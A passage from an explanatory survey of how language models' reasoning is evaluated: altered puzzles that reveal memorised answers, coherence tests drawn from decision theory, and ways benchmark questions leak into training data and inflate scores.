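- P(*E* | *G*) = 1, because the other doors hide the ordinary sheep and the car, and the host never reveals the car.
- P(*E* | *O*) = 0, because the only sheep left to reveal is the golden one.
- P(*E* | *C*) = 1/2, because the host picks at random between the two sheep.

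Bayes' rule gives

P(*G* | *E*) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

The player should therefore stay. In 300 games, the host would reveal the ordinary sheep about 150 times, and the first door would hide the golden sheep in 100 of those.

Several models answered "switch", which would still be right for a player who wanted the car, because in those 100 games the car is behind the remaining door. These models may have answered the original question instead of the changed one.

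### Is the changed problem just harder?

Lower scores on changed problems don't necessarily show that a model relied on memory, because any solver might do worse if the changes made the problems harder. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote mathematics problems to make them more difficult, and accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% relative to the original scores. GPT-5 was among the models that did worse. The same objection applies to the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, and Wu and colleagues concede that addition in base 9 or 11 may be harder than in base 10.

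Testing people on the same problems can help to answer this objection. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to puzzle over. The researchers tested 100 people and nine models:

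| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |

The changed riddles were easier for people, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores on them. In 90.8% of their errors on these riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event invites people to look for a trick, but the human participants saw the same question. The models ran without extended reasoning. It might have helped them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well without it.

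Another control is to use an unfamiliar problem with the same logic. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must say whether all of them can end up the same colour. In the original puzzle, they can't. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the originals but only 62.9% of the easy versions, while o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

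The researchers then gave 64 of the easy versions a new story. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change clubs when they meet. All nine models did better with the new story. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, GPT-4o from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%, a gain of only about three problems. This is stronger evidence that models rely on remembered solutions than a drop in accuracy from the original to the changed problem, because the new story keeps the logic and removes only the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

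Examiners can also count how many errors reproduce the old solution. On the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave 39 wrong answers, and in 22 of them it nearly copied the original puzzle's solution. For 15 of the 18 models in MATH-Perturb, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard versions repeated the old answer. That count misses errors where a model applies the old method and gets a new wrong number. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's to memorisation. If the same share held for all of its roughly 60 errors, avoiding those due to memorisation would raise its score from 78.5% to about 87%, still below its 94.3% on the originals. On this rough estimate, memorisation explains about half of the fall, and greater difficulty may explain much of the rest.

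Giving the original problem's answer to a changed problem is stronger evidence of recall when other mistakes are unlikely to produce that answer. A model that answers 1/12 to the new seating problem has probably recalled the original answer. A model that answers "switch" to the sheep problem has picked one of only three options ("switch", "not switch" and "equivalent"), so we would need its trace or its answers to similar problems to tell whether it was recalling the classic solution.

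## Checking judgements and choices for consistency without an answer key

When examiners change a problem, they usually have to work out the new answer too. They can avoid this by asking several related questions and comparing the agent's answers. This tests coherence, the agreement among a system's own judgements or choices. For example, if an agent gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, the examiner can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing tomorrow's weather. The examiner only needs to know how the questions are related, so a program can generate as many new ones as the test requires.

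*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases such tests on representation theorems from decision theory. Each theorem states that a set of judgements or choices obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective could account for all of it. Because the rules are sufficient as well as necessary, an agent that obeys them can't fail any further test of the same standard on the same data. The tests are relevant to logical consistency and orderability of preference, two of Jiang and colleagues' four conditions of rationality.

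### Beliefs and sure losses

Suppose an agent must accept bets at the odds that its own probabilities imply. A bettor who places a bet of size *b* on an event with stated probability *p* gains *b*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and loses *bp* if it doesn't. A negative *b* is a bet against the event. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens.

De Finetti's theorem states that no Dutch book exists against an agent's stated probabilities if and only if they all fit a single probability measure. This means that some way of dividing a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes must yield every probability the agent stated.

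The agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain fails this test. A bettor can stake one half against each:

| | Bet against rain | Bet against no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It stays dry | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.1 |

No other choice of stakes guarantees more than 0.1 if the stakes add up to at most 1. Andrews uses this largest guaranteed profit as the measure of incoherence:

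*L* = max<sub>*b*</sub> min<sub>outcomes</sub> Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(1<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>), with Σ|*b*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ 1

Here 1<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it doesn't. A computer can find *L* quickly by linear programming, and *L* is 0 only when the probabilities are coherent. Without a cap on the stakes, a bettor could make any sure profit as large as they liked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses no cap and therefore records only whether a Dutch book exists. It checks three kinds of pairs: two descriptions of the same event, an event and another that it includes (rain tomorrow and rain tomorrow morning), and an event and its opposite. The conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem is an inconsistency of the second kind.

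Simple checks can miss incoherence that the full calculation finds. Suppose an agent gives each of three election candidates a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Each candidate's two figures add up to 100%, so they pass a check on opposite outcomes. But exactly one candidate will win, so the three chances of winning should also add up to 100%, and they add up to 120%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the full calculation to models' forecasts of events generated from stock-return data. They found substantial incoherence, which grew as the logical links between the events became richer. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

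Coherence also seems somewhat useful as a sign of accuracy. Andrews reports a 2025 finding by Paleka and colleagues that the consistency of models' forecasts predicted their accuracy. They also found substantial consistency violations, even in models that reasoned at length.

### Choices within a budget

To test choices, the examiner gives the agent prices and a budget, records what it buys, and repeats this at other prices. If the agent buys bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, it reveals that it likes X at least as much as Y. These comparisons can form chains, so if it also reveals that it likes Y at least as much as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z.

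The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids choices that contradict this ranking. If X ranks at least as high as Y, the agent must never buy Y when X costs strictly less. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if the agent could have been maximising the same utility function (a numerical score for bundles) in every choice. If such a function exists, there is one that is continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, extra units never add more than earlier ones).

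Consider an agent that buys apples and pears on two days:

| | Price of an apple, a pear | What it buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1, £2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | £5 | £4 |
| Tuesday | £2, £1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | £5 | £4 |

On Monday the agent paid £5 for its basket of goods when the basket it bought on Tuesday would have cost £4, so it apparently prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday it paid more for that day's basket than Monday's would have cost, which suggests the opposite preference, so no utility function can explain both choices.

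The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. For a given share *e*, the examiner counts another bundle as affordable only if it cost at most *e* times what the agent spent. The index is the highest *e* up to which the choices don't conflict. In this example, the £4 basket counts as affordable only if 4 ≤ 5*e*, so the index is 0.8. People often take this to mean that the agent wasted up to 20% of its money, although Andrews notes that the economist Echenique has questioned common interpretations of the index. The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that randomly drawn prices avoid this problem as long as the agent always spends its whole budget.

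Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 on budgeting tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which gave the model few chances to contradict itself. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of 154 consumers (13%) satisfied GARP in a longer test with 50 budgets. That pass rate is not directly comparable with GPT-3.5's average index, because an agent can break GARP once and still have an index close to 1.

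An agent can have coherent beliefs and coherent preferences but fail to combine them. For example, it may put the chance of rain at 80% and then spend its budget as if rain were unlikely. A theorem by Echenique and Saito covers this case by giving the exact conditions under which a set of investments is consistent with one set of probabilities and one utility function for money. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

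### Gambles and portfolios

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four classic axioms of expected-utility theory:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A refusal to compare them or a different choice in the second order was a violation.
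- Transitivity: preferences don't run in a circle. The researchers asked about every pair in a set of three. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death.
- Continuity: preferences change without jumps. The model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise. As *p* rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5, the model should have switched to the gamble only once.
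- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two options doesn't reverse the preference between them. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should still prefer the $30 option when each comes with a 33% chance of getting $10 instead.

Models that reasoned before answering broke these axioms less often than models that didn't, across different families and sizes. But the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise money, so those questions had right answers that a model could find by calculating averages. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect better arithmetic rather than more stable preferences.

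Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did not let their 12 models reason at all. Each model chose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, A or B. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model got a perfect score for favouring portfolios with a higher return and lower risk. Other scores varied much more, as these six models show:

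| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |

In the first column, A and B were the same portfolio. A model with no bias would choose each letter half the time and score 1, but most models nearly always chose the same letter.

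For the last column, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two and measured the factor *r* by which the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed. The score is 2/(1 + *r*). A low score can exaggerate the inconsistency. If a model's chance of choosing A over B rises from 99% to 99.9%, the odds go from 99:1 to 999:1 and the score is about 0.18, although the model's choice would hardly ever change. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

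The high transitivity scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers removed the effect of position before calculating them. Suppose a model's log-odds favour the first option by 2 and portfolio X over portfolio Y by 0.5. Its log-odds for the first option are then 2.5 when X comes first and 1.5 when Y does. Half the difference between these values is 0.5, which counts as a preference for X. This describes the model's leaning correctly, but a user who asks once will usually get whichever portfolio comes first.

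### Better versions of the same thing

If a model prefers a new park to a new museum, it should also prefer a better park to the same museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar built a test on this principle in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took statements from a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who had reported that larger models have more coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement, making a seven-step ladder. People reviewed the ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 for which GPT-5.5's judgements reliably matched the order of the steps.

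Each model compared every step of each seven-step ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options swapped in half the trials. The 3,000 resulting curves per model each show how often each step of one ladder beat one fixed statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. The researchers also counted the curves with a statistically significant trend.

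| Model | Never falls, without → with reasoning | Significant trend, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |

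When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better one at least 90% of the time, so most of the failures contradicted the models' own judgements. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves coherence more than size does. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning.

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall for five of the six models but lowered the share with a significant trend for all six, probably because it made more curves flat. A flat curve never falls, so it passes the main test. That is reasonable if every version of the park is better than the museum. But a model that always chose the first option would also get a perfect score, because it would choose the park in exactly half the trials at every step. Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat average curves. The main test should therefore be read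 together with the trend.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral choices fit any ranking at all. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose the worse of two briefly described wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. They answered in a single token, without reasoning. The seven principles form 21 pairs, and each model judged all 21 at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

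They took the probability of each answer directly from the model. A model that chooses one wrong over another 70% of the time isn't necessarily irrational, so the researchers needed a rule for how much variation to allow. They used three:

| Rule | What a set of choices must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, which each choice follows at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
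| High certainty | One ranking, which each choice follows at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| General random utility | A mixture of rankings, with one drawn for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The rules can disagree. Suppose an agent draws one of the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* at random before each choice. It then chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, each two-thirds of the time. No single ranking fits all three of these preferences, so the agent fails the weak utility rule, but it satisfies the random utility rule because every ranking it draws is transitive.

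The 36 passes are far more than chance would produce. If each of the 21 choices were equally likely to go either way, about one set in 416 would form a ranking (7!/2<sup>21</sup>). However, the rankings were unstable, which is more worrying. Swapping the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For example, Grok ranked physical harm first in one order and second to last in the other.

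Averaging hid this instability. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models satisfied both the weak and the random utility rules, and their rankings were almost the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages satisfied the random utility rule, although all 12 of its separate sets had failed it. Someone who saw only the averages would have found a shared moral ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. The materials may partly explain that ranking, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level.

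### Why the results differ

These studies could give very different impressions of the same model. The two studies that switched reasoning on and off suggest that it explains some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the models in the portfolio study also answered with a single token and were nearly always transitive. The subject matter probably helped them, since a portfolio comes with two numbers that a model can weigh the same way every time, whereas a bribe and an insult have no common scale.

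The studies also treat random variation and the order of the options differently:

| Study | Type of reply | Treatment of the two orders | What must be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | With and without reasoning | A changed choice breaks completeness | Each question or small group of questions |
| Buchanan and Foster | Single token | Removed by averaging | Each group of three portfolios |
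| Ajayi and colleagues | With and without reasoning | Pooled | Each curve of seven win rates |
| Wasson and colleagues | Single token | Tested separately | All 21 choices in a set |

The last column matters more than it may seem to, because seven principles form 35 groups of three and a set passes only if all 35 are transitive. If each group had an independent 98% chance of being transitive, only 49% of sets would pass (0.98<sup>35</sup>). This is a rough guide because the groups overlap, but it shows that half the sets can fail even when 98% of groups are transitive.

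It seems best to score the two orders separately and also report the average. The average can reveal a weak preference that position obscures, and the separate scores show whether a user would see it. Examiners should also test models in the mode people will use. Wasson and colleagues could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned, so they leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive.

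### Questionnaires about rationality

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a much broader benchmark in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, covering psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour. They tested 20 models released between 2022 and 2024 and compared them with published human results.

Many of its questionnaires ask for self-ratings. In one, the model is told to act as a survey participant and rate statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" from 1 to 6, and a higher average counts as more rational. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves, and most also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. These ratings measure how a model describes itself, and Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that models' self-reported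 values don't predict their later judgements. A coherence test compares what a model does in one case with what it does in another, which is harder to fake.

Other parts of the benchmark have an answer key. Some are reasoning puzzles, and others are games scored by how close the model comes to the game-theoretic solution. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the benchmark counts betrayal as rational. When the game is repeated endlessly, cooperation can be in both players' interest, so the benchmark rewards it. Most models did worse than people in the strategic games but better than people in the games that reward cooperation and coordination. Scores on the published questionnaires may be too high, because the questions may have appeared in the models' training data.

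The benchmark covers many things that people call rational, but its scores are hard to combine because a high total could come from good logic or from a flattering self-description. The coherence tests cover far less, but a failure on one is easier to interpret.

### Coherent and still wrong

An agent that gives a desert town a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of no rain every day is coherent, but checking whether its probabilities are accurate requires weather records. Andrews points out that an agent's forecasts can also match the observed frequencies for many events and still contradict one another.

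Coherent preferences can still be bad. A shopping agent that always spends half its budget on apples and half on pears satisfies GARP at any prices, even if its user is allergic to pears. Andrews suggests using his measures as penalties in training, but warns that they can't replace other goals, since a model that passes every test may consistently pursue terrible aims. Buchanan and Foster showed how freely a developer can choose a model's aims. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards two different attitudes to risk, and the models' choices closely matched the targets.

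Some violations may be reasonable. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which standard expected utility theory rules out when it treats beliefs as precise probabilities. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models had this preference almost without exception. An examiner who considers this caution sensible needs weaker axioms. According to Andrews, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests people's investments against both the standard theory and alternatives that allow for such caution.

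One model may also have to play roles that call for different choices. When advising a pensioner, it should avoid risks that it might recommend to a venture-capital fund. Pooling the two sets of answers would produce contradictions that neither client would encounter. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for coherence only within that role. Conflicting answers to reworded versions of a question in the same role still count against the agent. However, assigning a role can itself reduce consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as experts, such as economists or biotechnology specialists, made them substantially less likely to satisfy GARP.

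## How test questions reach a model and how much they raise its score

Coherence tests can use new questions each time, but most benchmarks and the classic tests of human rationality reuse the same questions for years. The questions and their answers spread to websites, code libraries and textbooks, so a model can be trained on them or find them during the test.

### Six routes

Suppose a benchmark includes the problem about Ana's change, whose answer is £8. An agent can gain an advantage on it in six ways:

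| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The training data includes a web page with the problem and its answer. |
| Paraphrase or translation | The training data includes the same problem about Ben, or in Arabic. |
| Practice on the type | The model trains on thousands of other problems about change. |
| Another model's outputs | The model trains on a stronger model's solution to the problem. |
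| Tuning against the test | The developer tries many versions of the model and keeps the one with the best score. |
| Search during the test | The agent finds the answer online. |

Developers try to filter out exact copies, but some get through. Olmo 3 is a model whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that this data contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. (The developers have since fixed the error.)

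Reworded copies are harder to filter out. The researchers searched for semantic duplicates, training items that look different from a test item but contain what a model needs to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does this. However, they also counted items that pose a more general problem than the test item does, so some duplicates may be material that any programming course would cover.

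Practice on one type of problem is harder to classify. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. The second model's score would still predict fairly well how it does on more problems of that type, but it would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

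Training on another model's outputs can expose a model to test answers without the developer's knowledge. The developer may remove every test question from its own data, then train on solutions from a stronger model that has memorised the answers.

Tuning against a public test can inflate a score even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a model, each with an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 59% by luck, so reporting that score overstates the model's accuracy by about nine points. Google's use of IMO-Bench while developing Gemini Deep Think carried this kind of risk.

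### A simple estimate

If some of a benchmark's questions have leaked, the expected score is

score = (1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *r*

If a share *q* of the test questions leaked, the leak raises an agent's score by *q* × (*r* − *c*), where *c* is the agent's accuracy without leaks and *r* is its accuracy on the leaked questions. If *q* is 20%, *c* is 50% and *r* is 95%, the score is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 59%, which is nine points higher than without leaks. The same leak adds only one point for an agent whose accuracy without leaks is 90%, so leaks can make weak agents look closer to strong ones.

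The formula holds only if the leaked questions are as hard as the rest and the leak doesn't affect accuracy on the other questions. If the agent would have solved 80% of the leaked questions anyway, the leak adds only 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.80), or three points. If training on the leaked questions raises accuracy on the rest from 50% to 60%, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 67%. *r* may also be far below 95%, depending on how often the model saw a question, how closely the copy matched the test, what training came afterward and how the examiner runs the model.

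### Experiments with deliberate leaks

The effect of a leak is hard to measure after the fact. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points. It treats this drop as evidence of familiarity with the original wording, but the new wording may also have made some questions harder. Researchers can get a cleaner estimate by deliberately leaking questions to one model and comparing its score with that of a model that did not receive them.

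Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems and their solutions. The models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline with ten copies or fewer, but their scores rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, so the gains came from memorised text. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability to begin with. A larger model might also learn something useful from leaked solutions.

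Even a single leaked copy made the test solutions easier for most of the models to predict than unlimited training on clean text would have, by the researchers' estimate. The scores didn't show this effect, so a leak can leave a clear trace in a model without raising its score.

Recall is more fragile when a model has to write out a solution than when it picks an option. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the memorised text, the model has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens and a 2% chance of reproducing 400. In heavily contaminated models, the probability of a match rose with each token, so they could reproduce long solutions when they always chose the most likely token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the choice of token more random, cut the scores of models that had seen 1,000 copies of the test by a factor of about 40. Further training on new text also weakened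 the effect of a leak.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 database and Python tasks that reasoning alone cannot solve. Each task offers four values, and only a private registry records which one is assigned to the task's key. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small additions to the model), each on the registry entries for a different half of the tasks, so every task had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that hadn't.

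The unexposed adapters scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, with both extremes on database tasks (Mistral 7B gained the least and Gemma 4 31B the most). Accuracy on the leaked tasks was still only 28% to 36%, even though training had repeated each entry 32 times in each of two formats. The gain also depends on settings Singh chose, such as how strongly to apply the adapters, so these figures can't be used as a general correction for leaked benchmarks.

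The gains remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when he renamed the fields in the data (2.8 to 5.6 points), whereas rewording had eliminated the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Singh's models had to remember only which value went with a key, and the key stayed the same in every version.

Test questions can also reach a model in translation. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four open models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved, with Mistral-7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. The comparison models didn't train on a similar number of unrelated Arabic questions, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where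 the models had less need to remember answers because the test supplies a passage containing them.

### Gains on questions that never leaked

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether leaked questions also help with the rest of a benchmark. They split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. MuSR, the third benchmark, poses reasoning problems in the form of stories. The table gives accuracy on the leaked half and then on the other half:

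| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies | After reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 87.5%, 87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 39.2%, 36.2% |

(The researchers tried several kinds of rewording for MuSR and ZebraLogic. The table shows one for each.)

On MuSR, the model did as well on questions whose copies it had never seen as on those whose copies it had. The formula would not count any of this gain, because it uses accuracy on the unleaked half as the clean score. The results for the other two benchmarks are less clear, because MBPP's figures have standard errors of more than three points and Olmo 3 had already seen about half of ZebraLogic.

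The researchers call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. After MuSR training, Olmo 3's score on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat at 28%. This is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because the score was close to the 24% expected from guessing. Training on reworded MBPP copies also raised the model's score on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it may have learned something more general from them.

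The solutions may matter as much as the questions, since the gains were larger when a better model wrote the MuSR solutions. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned a stronger model's method for this kind of story, which is a real but narrow skill.

In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed reworded MuSR questions into ordinary training data. They included four copies of each leaked question per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unleaked half than after training on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap came from the clean version getting worse during training. The rate was realistic for a single question, but the researchers leaked 125 questions at once, so MuSR problems made up 5% of the training data.

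### Random rewards and MATH-500

Leaks can also mislead researchers about which training methods improve reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, normally the correct ones. In 2025, researchers reported that some Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, even when the rewards were random. Llama models gained little or nothing.

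Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced this to leaked data. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

The training algorithm helps explain how random rewards could bring out remembered answers. It stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability falls below 0.8 times or rises above 1.2 times its old value. If a token starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, so only the lower limit can take effect, and random rewards tend to make the token even likelier. If a token starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel out. A memorised solution consists largely of likely tokens, so this bias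 makes the model more likely to produce it.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on these problems, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that leaked data was the main cause of the improvement on MATH-500. The evidence of a leak is strong, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the new problems, which are long sums with decimal answers, also differ from competition problems in other ways. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Before this training, the model already scored much higher without the standard chat format.

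### Psychology problems that are printed everywhere

Classic tests of rationality such as the Linda problem and the Cognitive Reflection Test also rely on a tempting wrong answer, so they test people's thinking only if they don't already know the problem. In the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The problem appears in many books and articles with both answers and an explanation, so a model may have learned either answer from these texts, reasoned its way to "5 cents", or reached "10 cents" by making the same mistake as people.

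Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, reduced this problem by writing 150 new items in the style of the test. In one, a growing colony of bats fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver must work out when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the colony doubles daily, so the right answer is 59. They gave the items to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4:

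| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The earliest models rarely gave the tempting but wrong answer that people give, because they mostly failed to understand the question. This error became common as models grew more capable, then nearly disappeared with ChatGPT.

One possible explanation is that the ChatGPT models usually worked through the problem in writing before answering. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra raised its accuracy from 5% to 28%. But when the researchers told the ChatGPT models to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-4 still scored 88%, down from 95%, and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly.

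Practice on similar problems could explain how the models answered correctly without written reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples of each type of item before asking a new one. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples on items about machines making widgets, and from 12% to 92% after seven on doubling problems like the one about the bats. The widget problems can all be solved by repeating the duration in the question, and the doubling problems by subtracting one from the total time. Testing with new items therefore prevents a model from recalling exact answers, but not from applying a memorised rule.

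Another test used 50 questions with a false assumption, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" (It was Noah.) These questions share no formula, yet accuracy rose from 18% for GPT-3-davinci-003 to 88% for ChatGPT-4. This suggests that the newer models had learned more than a few arithmetic rules. But every question contained an error, so a model that had learned to object to such questions would also do well. Hagendorff and colleagues also expected the models' greater general ability to bring some improvement, and OpenAI had published too little about their training to show what caused the rise.

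Unlike some studies from that period, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of the models' wrong answers to classic problems did not match the usual human mistakes. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like mistakes, but they accounted for only 21.7% of its responses.

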